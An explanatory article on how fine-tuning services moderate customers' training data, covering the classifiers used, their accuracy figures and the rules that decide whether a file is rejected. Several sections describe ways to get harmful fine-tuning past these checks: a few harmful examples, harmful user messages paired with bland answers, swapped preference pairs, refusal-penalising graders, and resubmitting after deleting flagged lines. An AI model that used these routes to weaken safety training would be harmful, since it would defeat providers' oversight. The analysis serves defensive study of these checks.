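# Per-example moderation of training data in fine-tuning services

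## Fine-tuning services and why providers check the data

A fine-tuning service is a hosted product in which a customer uploads examples of the behaviour it wants, and an AI company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon trains a copy of its own model on them. The company usually checks the examples for harmful content before training. The common form of this check is per-example moderation, in which a classifier scores each example without regard to the rest of the file.

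Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training, and fine-tuning adjusts them. A customer could instead include long instructions in every request, but that doesn't change the weights and costs money each time. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a walkthrough of tuning a model to summarise medical papers, reports task accuracy of 70–80% before tuning and 88–95% after, with much shorter prompts.

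By January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to, according to *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, newcomers to the service lost access on 7 May 2026, customers who had not recently used a tuned model lost it on 2 July, and nobody can start a new job after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

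In a hosted service, the provider keeps the weights. Microsoft, for instance, gives the customer exclusive use of the tuned model and lets them delete it but not download it.

### What one training example looks like

Customers usually supply their data as a JSONL file, a text format that puts one complete record on each line. Each record is one training example. A library that wanted a model to answer readers' questions might include this line:

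```
{"messages": [{"role": "system", "content": "You answer questions for a public library."}, {"role": "user", "content": "Can I renew a book twice?"}, {"role": "assistant", "content": "Yes, unless another reader has reserved it."}]}
```

In each training example, the system message sets the model's role, the user message holds the question, and the assistant message holds the answer the model should learn to give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones.

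Training then changes the weights so that the model gives those answers a higher probability. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal this way for a file of $m$ examples, each with a system message $s_i$, a user message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

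Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change that training makes to them. Each example adds a penalty that grows as its target answer becomes less likely. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gives the answer a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if the probability is 1%. The sum has no term for safety, so a line that answers a request for malware with working code enters it the same way as the library line. Because a model with good refusals gives the malware answer a tiny probability, that line starts with a large penalty.

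### From upload to serving

Details differ between vendors, but the general order of events is this:

1. The customer uploads the file.
2. The service validates the format, for example that every line is a proper record and that the file has enough of them.
3. The service checks the content. Per-example moderation sits here.
4. The provider trains a copy of the model on the data.
5. The provider tests the finished model, typically by sending it harmful requests and grading the answers.
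6. The provider serves the model, and the customer sends it requests over the internet.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which dates from when GPT-4o was the company's most advanced tunable model, describes both checks for its Azure cloud. If the data check finds harmful content above a set severity, the training job fails and the customer pays nothing. If the finished model gives harmful answers too often, the customer cannot deploy it. The order of OpenAI's checks is harder to tell from outside, because its job statuses (validating files, queued, running, succeeded, failed and cancelled) don't include a separate one for a content check. OpenAI does say that it tests the finished model by grading answers in 13 categories of harm, and that it blocks deployment if too many fail in any one category.

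The check at step 3 takes little compute compared with a training run, but it happens before the tuned model exists, so the provider has to predict from the data how training on it will affect the model. The test at step 5 measures the tuned model's behaviour directly, but only on the requests that the provider thought to include.

### Why providers check

Models learn to refuse harmful requests through training. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences against harmful fine-tuning, describes the usual sequence. A provider first teaches its model to follow instructions and then to refuse harmful ones, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, an expensive process in which people's ratings steer the model. The customer's fine-tuning run comes afterwards and is much lighter, often adjusting only a small set of added weights. The provider doesn't repeat the expensive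 training after this run, so it is in effect assuming that the model will still refuse harmful requests.

If a provider doesn't check the training data, any harmful answers from the fine-tuned model come from the provider's own servers. According to *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), the host is therefore responsible for safety and may be legally liable. The customer may not intend any harm. Qi and colleagues imagine a firm that fine-tunes a model into a chatbot for high school students, trusts the original model's refusals, and never finds out that its own data weakened them.

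Most of this concern began with experiments from October 2023 by a team from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could tune only by uploading files to OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. To measure safety, they wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

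The openly harmful data consisted of 10, 50 or 100 examples from a collection of harmful conversations published by Anthropic, each confirmed by hand to be harmful. Each example contained a system message telling the model always to carry out users' instructions, a harmful request, and an answer that complied. None of the test requests appeared in the training data. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo with five passes over ten examples cost under $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. With a hundred examples, the rate reached 91.8%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to about 80% with fifty.

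Ten examples is also the smallest file that OpenAI's service accepts. The damage spread well beyond the content of the examples. In the Stanford HAI brief, several of the same researchers take this as a sign that the tuning taught the models little new and instead removed the guardrails on what they could already do. As far as the team could tell, none of their uploads triggered the training-data moderation that OpenAI had announced.

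Qi and colleagues also ran the experiment with data that nobody would call harmful. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers that developers often use to make models more helpful, and went through each of them once:

- GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5% to 31.8% on Alpaca, and from 4.5% to 23.9% on Dolly.
- Llama-2 rose from 0.3% to 16.1% on Alpaca, and from 0.6% to 12.1% on Dolly.

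The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system message. On Llama-2, more aggressive training settings generally made the loss of safety worse. Qi and colleagues suggest that the loss may occur because the model forgets some of its safety training as it learns other things, or because being helpful and being harmless are inherently in tension.

A provider's content check could find ten openly harmful examples, and finding them would prevent most of the damage. But even a perfect classifier would pass the Alpaca file, because it has no harmful examples to find.

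Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms both results on newer models with public weights. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found that Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B refused only 25–33% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, found that fine-tuning on ordinary data lowered refusal rates in 15 of 16 models, with drops of 26 to 44 percentage points for the Dolly dataset. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a change in the same direction in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

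The evidence for closed models is less clear. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tuned GPT-4o-mini on Dolly and Alpaca through OpenAI's service, and it became less harmful than the original. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards during training or when serving the model, which nobody outside the company could separate from the effect of the data. So Qi's figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo shouldn't be taken as a measure of what OpenAI's service lets through today. The exact percentages in this field are also imprecise. In one setting, Fraser and colleagues trained the same small model on the same data with different random seeds and got harmfulness scores from 73% to 82%, though that spread is far smaller than a jump from 1.8% to 88.8%.

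### How a check can go wrong

A moderation classifier is a model that takes a text or an image and returns a score or verdict for each category of harmful content, such as violence or hate. Where it returns scores, the provider picks a threshold, and an example counts as flagged when its score is above that threshold. Suppose a customer uploads 1,000 examples, of which 20 are harmful. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

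| | Harmful | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 5 (missed) | 970 |

A false positive is an acceptable example that the check flags or an acceptable file that it blocks. Recall is the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. A lower threshold catches more of the harmful examples but usually flags more acceptable ones.

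Qi and colleagues measured recall on the 100 harmful answers in their largest attack file. OpenAI's public Moderation API, a free classifier that differs from the company's check on training files, flagged 21 of them. At a threshold of 0.7, Google's Perspective API flagged 17 and the open-source tool Detoxify flagged 27. GPT-4, using a written policy and a grading guide, gave all 100 its top score for harm. Poor recall was therefore a weakness of the first three tools rather than of checking in general, at least for material this blatant. The test did not measure precision, because the set contained no acceptable examples that a tool could flag by mistake.

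Recall matters a good deal when so few harmful examples can damage a model. If a file contains 40 harmful examples and the provider removes those flagged by a classifier with 75% recall, ten remain. Qi and colleagues needed ten, although their file contained nothing else, and these ten would be mixed with harmless examples.

Precision depends on the customers as well as the classifier. The classifier in the table wrongly flags about one in a hundred acceptable examples, so it would flag about ten in a clean file of 1,000. If nearly all customers are honest, most of the flags a provider sees may be false positives, even at this low error rate.

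## How a classifier judges one training example

Before scoring a training example, a provider has to convert the record to text and choose how much of that text to give the classifier at once. These choices can affect the verdict as much as the classifier itself. Vendors publish a fair amount about their classifiers for live traffic (requests sent to a finished model), but much less about how they apply classifiers to training files.

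### From record to verdict

The software first extracts the text from the record's fields. The library example yields three strings: the system message, the question and the answer. Other records also contain images or tool calls, which the model uses to have outside software do something, such as look up an order. According to *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its public classifier, the classifier covers the arguments and results of tool calls in live traffic, but not the names, descriptions or schemas of the tools. The guide deals only with live traffic, so it doesn't establish whether the check on training files has the same gap. If it does, harmful text in a tool description would go unscored.

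The software can score each message alone, score the prompt and the answer separately, or score the whole conversation as one text. A message like "How long would that take?" is harmless alone but may be harmful after a question about stealing a car. Scoring the whole conversation keeps that context but doesn't show which message caused a flag. For live traffic, OpenAI returns one result for the input and another for the output. Microsoft's *Content filtering* (2024) describes the Azure filter, which also separates the prompt from the answer. Within the prompt, the filter checks only the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

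A training example has no single "latest" message to judge, since the model may learn from every answer in it. Azure's error messages are the best public clue to what its training-data check treats as one unit. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, quotes an error message that reports 70 hits for violence and gives line numbers for a sample of the harmful lines. Each line is one training example, so Azure reports its verdicts per example, though it may score the messages within each line separately.

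Azure's public text classifier accepts at most 10,000 characters per request, according to Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* reference, so software that uses it has to split a longer record and combine the results. The natural rule is to flag the record if any piece is over the threshold, but this makes false positives more likely for long records. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of acceptable pieces, and its errors are independent, an acceptable record of ten pieces has a $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 10\%$ chance of being flagged. Splitting can also separate a harmful request from the refusal that follows it. Neither Microsoft's description of its training-data check nor OpenAI's moderation guide explains how the company handles long training examples.

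The classifier then returns a score for each category. OpenAI's current public model, omni-moderation, has 13 categories and scores each from 0 to 1, where a higher number means more confidence that the content belongs in the category. Six of the categories work on images as well as text. The other seven, including hate and illicit advice, always score 0 for an image without text.

Write $s_c(x)$ for the score of text $x$ in category $c$, and $t_c$ for the threshold in that category. The usual rule is:

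$$\text{flag}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_c(x) > t_c \text{ for at least one category } c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In an example from OpenAI's guide, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the model flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it doesn't. The guide doesn't give the threshold for either category. Customers who call the public API can ignore OpenAI's flags and set their own thresholds, though OpenAI warns that these may need recalibrating when it upgrades the model. Customers can't set thresholds for a check on training files. Microsoft uses fixed thresholds for its safety evaluations, and its description of the data check refers to a "specified severity level" without naming the level. The public scores also don't always predict the results of the hidden checks. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024)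 and *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, both describe data that passed the public API and then failed a vendor's check.

### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

The most common kind of moderation classifier learns from texts that people have labeled harmful or acceptable. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) explains how OpenAI built an early version of its public classifier, and OpenAI still cites the paper for the method behind omni-moderation.

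The team began with written definitions of five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They added separate outputs for three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence. The definitions allow for context. Medical and sex-education material is acceptable, and so is a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it. But "I will kill you" counts as violence even though it could be a line from a novel.

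The classifier itself is a small language model of the GPT type. The team removed the layer that predicts the next word and put eight small networks, or heads, in its place. The shared part of the model turns a text $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, and each head turns that list into one score:

$$s_c(x) = f_c(h(x)), \qquad c = 1, \dots, 8$$

Separate heads worked better than one larger network with eight outputs, because the categories interfered with each other less.

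Finding enough harmful text to learn from was harder. In a sample of real prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so labelling random prompts would find few examples of either. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. They took some prompts at random, some that the model scored as likely harmful, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of the prompts chosen this way had at least one harmful label, compared with 3.4% of random prompts.

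A classifier of this kind can mistakenly learn to treat the mention of a demographic group as hateful. An early version rated the words "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Another model rated "all immigrants." as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training texts with that phrase were hateful. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with both demographic groups and objects like a black blanket, so that the model had to learn which combinations were hateful. This reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The classifier also handled typos and deliberate misspellings poorly.

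### What the published accuracy figures mean

OpenAI reports accuracy as AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Lowering a classifier's threshold from 1 to 0 raises its recall from 0 to 1, usually at the cost of precision. Plotting precision against recall gives a curve, and the area under it is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall:

$$\text{AUPRC} \approx \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\, P_k$$

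where $R_k$ and $P_k$ are the recall and precision after flagging the $k$ highest-scoring texts.

Suppose a classifier ranks five texts from most to least suspicious, and the true labels in that order are harmful, harmful, acceptable, harmful, acceptable. Recall rises by a third at each harmful text. Precision at those points is 1, 1 and 3/4, so the AUPRC is about 0.92. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random ranking gets about the share of harmful texts in the test set. An AUPRC that is impressive when few of the texts are harmful can therefore be poor when half of them are.

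OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the current model's results on text, measured at its release in September 2024. The table lists them beside the 2022 results from Markov and colleagues.

| Category | 2022 model | omni-moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
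| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Intent to self-harm | – | 0.826 |
| Graphic violence | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Illicit advice | – | 0.747 |
| Illicit advice involving violence | – | 0.725 |
| Hateful threats | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Self-harm instructions | – | 0.673 |
| Threatening harassment | – | 0.637 |

The two columns are only roughly comparable. OpenAI cites the same public collection of texts for both, but the 2022 labels had no category for illicit advice, so the later test must differ in some way.

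For training data, the order of the categories matters more than the change since 2022. Qi and colleagues' attack files consisted of answers that complied with harmful requests. The closest categories, illicit advice and self-harm instructions, are in the lower half of the table. The model does best on sexual content, which is often recognisable from its vocabulary. How-to advice is harder to identify this way because instructions for a crime can use the same words as instructions for a repair.

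AUPRC also averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't give the recall or precision at the one threshold a vendor has chosen. OpenAI measured it on public text rather than on training files, and the difference could matter a good deal. When Markov and colleagues tested their classifier on real user traffic, the version trained on public and synthetic text got an AUPRC of only 0.09 for self-harm. After they added 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic to its training set, it got 0.62. Training files differ from both public text and user traffic, with repeated system messages and stock answers.

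### Language models that apply a written policy

A trained classifier infers the rules only from labeled examples, whereas a general language model can take the written policy as input along with the text and judge whether the text violates it.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early form of this method:

1. Policy experts write the rules and label a small set of texts according to them.
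2. GPT-4 gets the rules and labels the same texts without access to the experts' answers.
3. Where the two disagree, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for ambiguities in the rules and rewrite them.
4. The experts repeat the second and third steps until they are satisfied.

OpenAI reported that labeling text with GPT-4 cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. A company that needs to check a lot of text can also train a much smaller classifier on GPT-4's labels.

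In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models with public weights and 20 billion or 120 billion parameters, built to judge content against a written policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a policy and a piece of content, which can be a single message or a full chat, then writes out its reasoning and gives a conclusion. In the set-up on Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy goes in as the system message and the reply ends in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". Because the reply has no score, a provider that wants a stricter check has to write a stricter policy instead of adjusting a threshold.

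OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which a model received several policies at once and passed only if it judged the text correctly under every one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model passed 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, the internal tool that gpt-oss-safeguard imitates, scored 52.2%. Accuracy on individual policies is higher than these figures suggest. With ten policies, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right only about 48% of the time, if its errors were independent.

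The other tests used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ at a single operating point:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The hypothetical classifier from earlier, with 60% precision and 75% recall, would have an F1 score of 67%. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 82.9% on the moderation texts that OpenAI released in 2022, and 79–80% on ToxicChat, a collection of real questions to a chatbot. These scores are not directly comparable with the AUPRC figures in the table, because F1 measures a classifier at one threshold and AUPRC covers all thresholds.

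### Severity graders

A classifier's probability estimates how likely a text is to be violent, not how severe the violence is. Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's public moderation service, returns a severity level instead. Its predecessor, Content Moderator, used a yes-or-no classification for each type of content, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*.

Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines a scale from 0 to 7 for each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. On the self-harm scale, telling a colleague not to kill themselves over a project is level 0. A sentence about Oedipus stabbing his eyes is level 2, and a plea for advice from someone who has thoughts of self-harm is level 3. Mocking people who have died by suicide is level 4, and detailed instructions are level 6. The service can also round odd levels down, which leaves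 only 0, 2, 4 and 6. Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels* uses four grades for Azure's live filters: safe, low, medium and high.

A severity scale lets a provider accept mild material while still rejecting the worst, and explain its rule in words. A hospital that trains a model on conversations with distressed patients would have many examples at level 3 and should have none at level 6. But the grader still misjudges some levels, and even a small mistake changes the verdict if it crosses the cut-off.

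The four categories also leave gaps, and a check can only find what its categories describe, however accurate its scores are. A training example that answers a request for malware or for help with tax fraud doesn't fit any of the four. OpenAI's list has a category for illicit advice that could cover both. *ProGuard* (2025), a guard model that judges images and text, has a category for false information, such as fabricated news, which neither company lists separately.

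### Cost, new policies and languages

OpenAI's public API is free within a rate limit. Azure charges $0.38 for 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each, according to a pricing guide by Turbo360, which makes cost-management software for Azure. A file of 1,000 examples with 2,500 characters each would use 3,000 units and cost $1.14. A reasoning model costs more because it generates a chain of reasoning for every example, but the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to TechInformed's report on the model's release.

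In its own products, OpenAI uses two stages to save compute. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier with high recall flags content that might matter, and Safety Reasoner examines only the flagged content. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches. The method would suit training files better than live chat, since a customer who expects to wait for a training run will hardly notice a slower check.

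The three kinds of classifier differ more when the rules change. If a provider decides to allow malware analysis for security firms, it has to collect and label new examples to retrain a trained classifier, but with a policy model it only has to rewrite a paragraph. A severity grader is somewhere in between. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* page describes adjustable severity thresholds and lists of blocked terms, but neither lets the grader make a new distinction. OpenAI has published policies for teenagers' safety, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods, that a developer can give to gpt-oss-safeguard as prompts. However, OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks.

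Classifiers cover languages unevenly, and there is little evidence on their coverage. Only about 5% of the texts Markov and colleagues used for training were in languages other than English, and they had not rigorously tested their classifier on those languages. OpenAI reports that omni-moderation improved on its predecessor across forty languages, but its document for developers gives no accuracy figures by language. Microsoft trained Azure's text model on more than 100 languages and designed it to support eight: English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Italian, Portuguese, Japanese and French. Mozilla.ai lists the same eight in its guide *Azure Content Safety* and warns that quality may vary in others.

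OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages with a general-knowledge exam. The larger model, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 85% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba. The gap suggests that the model is also weaker at moderating Yoruba text, but the exam didn't test moderation.

### Refusals and abusive inputs

A live filter is meant to keep harmful text away from a user, whereas a check on training data is meant to predict what the model will learn. The training objective given earlier rewards the model for producing the answer $a_i$ after the messages $s_i$ and $u_i$, but not for producing the user's message. So the same hostile message can be part of a harmful example or a useful one, depending on the answer that follows it.

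Take a housing association that is training a support model. In one record, a furious tenant threatens his neighbour over a parking space and asks how to cut the brake lines of the neighbour's car without leaving evidence. The answer declines, because someone could die, and suggests a complaint to the housing office. A second record has the same message, but its answer gives the mechanical steps in a neutral tone. The first record would help the model keep its refusals and the second would weaken them. With invented scores for violence and a threshold of 0.5, a check might judge them like this:

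| Text that the classifier gets | Record with the refusal | Record with the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| User message only | 0.93, flagged | 0.93, flagged |
| Answer only | 0.15, passed | 0.30, passed |
| Whole exchange, trained classifier | 0.75, flagged | 0.95, flagged |
| Whole exchange, policy about the answer | passed | flagged |

The two records contain the same user message, so a classifier that scores only that message can't separate them and blocks the good record along with the bad one. A severity grader has the same problem with this message, since Microsoft's scale puts threats of violence at level 4.

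Scoring only the answer correctly lets the refusal through. It may also let the instructions through, because without the question they resemble a page from a repair manual. A more explicit answer would probably score higher, so this method works best on blatantly harmful answers.

The whole exchange contains enough information to judge it correctly, but a trained classifier may not use it. Its categories describe whether the text contains violence, and both records do. OpenAI's moderation guide warns developers that a refusal that discusses harmful content can still trigger a flag. In the example, a threshold of 0.85 would separate the two records, but it would also let through milder records with harmful answers.

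A service can give a policy model a rule written for training examples, such as "Flag the record if the assistant's answer gives practical help with violence. Do not flag a refusal." In principle, this rule correctly separates harmful answers from refusals. The published accuracy figures don't measure how reliably a model would apply such a rule to training examples, because OpenAI tested other policies on other texts.

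The same difficulty is clearest in classification tasks. A company that wants a model to spot threats in its users' posts has to train it on threats. Each record has an abusive post as the user message and a label, perhaps the single word "threat", as the answer. Any check that covers the user message will flag a large share of the file. Ayala's job failed the training-data check in this way, even though her organisation needed the flagged examples to build a classifier and already had Microsoft's approval to change the content filters on its deployed models.

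A classifier that scores only the answers would pass all these records, because a one-word label contains nothing to flag. It would also pass a file in which a customer hides harmful material in the user messages and trains on short answers that agree. Here too, the provider has to judge how the message and the answer relate, which it can't do by scoring either one alone.

### Preference pairs

Some fine-tuning services also offer direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons. Each record contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *Fine tuning Azure AI Foundry practical lessons* (2025), a developer's blog post, describes a trial in which every rejected answer was "I dunno". The developer concluded that this taught the model little, and planned to use long, exaggerated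 rejected answers next time to encourage calm, concise ones.

By the same logic, a customer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests more firmly might use a dangerous answer as the rejected one. The loss for a prompt $u$ with preferred answer $a^+$ and rejected answer $a^-$ is:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(a^+\mid u)}{p_0(a^+\mid u)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(a^-\mid u)}{p_0(a^-\mid u)}\right]\right)$$

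Here $p_0$ is the original model's probability and $p_\theta$ is that of the model in training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the original. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Swapping the two answers reverses the direction of training, so a file that trains a model to refuse would instead train it not to refuse, even though the text is unchanged.

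A check that scores all the text in a record together gives both files the same result. If it flags dangerous text anywhere, it blocks the customer who is trying to make the model safer. A check that scores only the preferred answer classifies both files correctly. But it would miss a file in which the preferred answers are bland and the rejected ones are proper refusals of harmful requests. Training on that file could also teach the model to refuse less. Microsoft's description of its data check doesn't distinguish between preferred and rejected answers.

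### Reinforcement fine-tuning

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the record may contain no answer. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or a model that scores answers. For each prompt, the model in training produces several answers, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide requires the last message in each record to come from the user. Extra fields can hold reference material for the grader, such as the solution to a puzzle.

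A classifier can score the prompts and any text in the extra fields, but those don't determine what the model learns. The same file of 200 dangerous requests is safety training if the grader gives refusals a high score, and an attack if it gives them a low one. Some graders are language models with written instructions that a moderation model could assess like other text. Others are Python code, and a few lines that mark down refusals contain nothing violent or hateful. Microsoft also has a private preview of graders that run on a remote server, so the scoring logic isn't in the training job.

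OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes automated screening of both the training set and the test set. Screening begins when the customer starts a job, not when they upload the files, and a file that has passed can be used in later jobs without delay. The customer chooses a grader for each job, so a file's earlier pass doesn't cover the grader in a later job, and any check on the grader has to be separate.

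Default moderation also affects people with no harmful purpose. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns that the moderation might obstruct some safety research, though OpenAI might agree to remove it. On Azure, the check apparently covers more than harmful content. SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a set of instructions for coding agents, warns that prompts asking a model to show its reasoning step by step may fail as "model reasoning extraction", and recommends plainer wording such as "Solve this problem".

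The answers that shape the model don't exist until training. To judge each one, a provider would have to run its classifier inside the training loop on several answers to every prompt, and repeat this on each pass through the file. Otherwise, it has to rely on the test of the finished model.

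## From flagged examples to a decision on the file

A classifier judges single examples, but the service needs a rule, called the file rule, for deciding what to do with the whole file. The service can drop the flagged examples and train on the rest, or reject the file if it contains any flag. It can also reject the file only when the flags exceed a certain count, share or severity, or send it to a human reviewer. With the same classifier, one rule may hardly affect honest customers while another blocks nearly all of them.

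### Dropping examples

Dropping flagged examples does an honest customer little harm when false positives are few and scattered. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable examples, a clean file of 1,000 loses about five. OpenAI follows this rule for images, leaving out any that show people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs, according to its *Vision fine-tuning* guide. But the loss can be much larger. In *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports losing 1,730 of 9,443 examples (18%) from a file they describe as nearly all plant photos. Some of those examples were lost because of broken links or invalid formats.

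The dropped examples are also rarely a random sample. If the check drops the threats from a threat detector's training file, the detector learns from harmless posts alone. Ayala ruled out deleting her 70 flagged lines for this reason.

A provider could instead alter a flagged example, for instance by blurring a face. In another forum thread, *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, an OpenAI employee said the company preferred to skip such images because blurring more often left customers with a model that performed poorly for no obvious reason.

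Dropping flagged examples removes only the harmful ones that the classifier finds. The provider still trains on the rest of the file, even when the flags are a reason to distrust it. If a classifier flags 300 of 1,000 examples, the other 700 deserve more suspicion than usual because they come from the same customer.

### Rejecting files

Rejecting the file avoids this, but an honest customer then has to work out what to change. One customer, in *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, deleted every example that OpenAI's public Moderation API put in any harmful category. That left 6% of the data, and OpenAI still refused it. Another, in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, got a file accepted after cutting it from 120 lines to 15. A third, in *Fine tuning is almost impossible*, made a separate file for each entry, containing ten copies of it, to find out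 which entries OpenAI would reject.

An attacker could use the same trick. If the error message lists the flagged lines, any customer can delete them and upload the file again, so the provider trains on the same data as if it had dropped them itself. Vague error messages are therefore safer for the provider, but they leave honest customers guessing what was flagged. The OpenAI employee wrote that the company had at first kept its error messages about images vague to prevent abuse.

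Some services combine the two rules by dropping flagged examples up to a limit and rejecting the file above it. In *Vision Finetuning failure*, OpenAI failed a job because it had skipped "too many images". Azure failed a job for exceeding its limit of 200 skipped examples, according to an error message that Hassan K (2025) quotes in *Training file*. Of the 1,062 problems listed, only 138 were about content, too few to exceed the limit on their own. Nearly all of these were supposed CAPTCHAs in what the customer described as engineering documents and pictures of equipment. The other problems were oversized files or files that the service didn't recognise as images.

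Under a severity rule, such as the one Microsoft describes for Azure, a single extreme example can block the whole file. This makes sense for material that a provider never wants to train on. It works less well against harm that builds up over many moderate examples, and one badly misgraded example is enough to block a legitimate file.

### How often a clean file fails

Let $f$ be the classifier's false positive rate on single examples and $n$ the number of examples in a clean file. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is:

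$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With $f$ = 0.5% and $n$ = 1,000, this chance is about 99.3%. With $f$ = 0.1%, it is about 63%. A rule that rejects a file on any flag therefore needs an extremely accurate classifier, unless the file is tiny. With ten examples and $f$ = 0.5%, the chance is only 5%.

Tolerating a few flags helps a lot. The number of false flags $X$ roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda = nf$, so the chance of more than $k$ flags is:

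$$P(X > k) \approx 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k} e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^j}{j!}$$

For clean files of 1,000 examples, the two rules compare like this:

| False positive rate | Average number of false flags | Rejected if any flag | Rejected if more than 10 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% | almost never |
| 0.5% | 5 | 99.3% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 10 | over 99.9% | 42% |
| 2% | 20 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 5% | 50 | over 99.9% | almost always |

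The last column rises steeply. A limit that is generous for a shop's customer-service file blocks almost every file from a field where the classifier makes a few more mistakes, such as emergency medicine. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, applies the same mathematics to systems that flag people who match several suspicious indicators. In one example, the system checks 100 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least three. People in one neighbourhood match each indicator by chance 0.5% of the time, and people in another do so 2% of the time. The system wrongly flags 1.4% of people in the first neighbourhood and 32% in the second, so a fourfold difference in the underlying rate becomes a 23-fold difference in false alarms.

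Pollanen argues that adjusting the threshold can't remove this kind of disparity. A fine-tuning provider could set a higher threshold for hospitals, which would let more of their clean files through. But a hospital's file could then also contain more harmful examples before the check stopped it.

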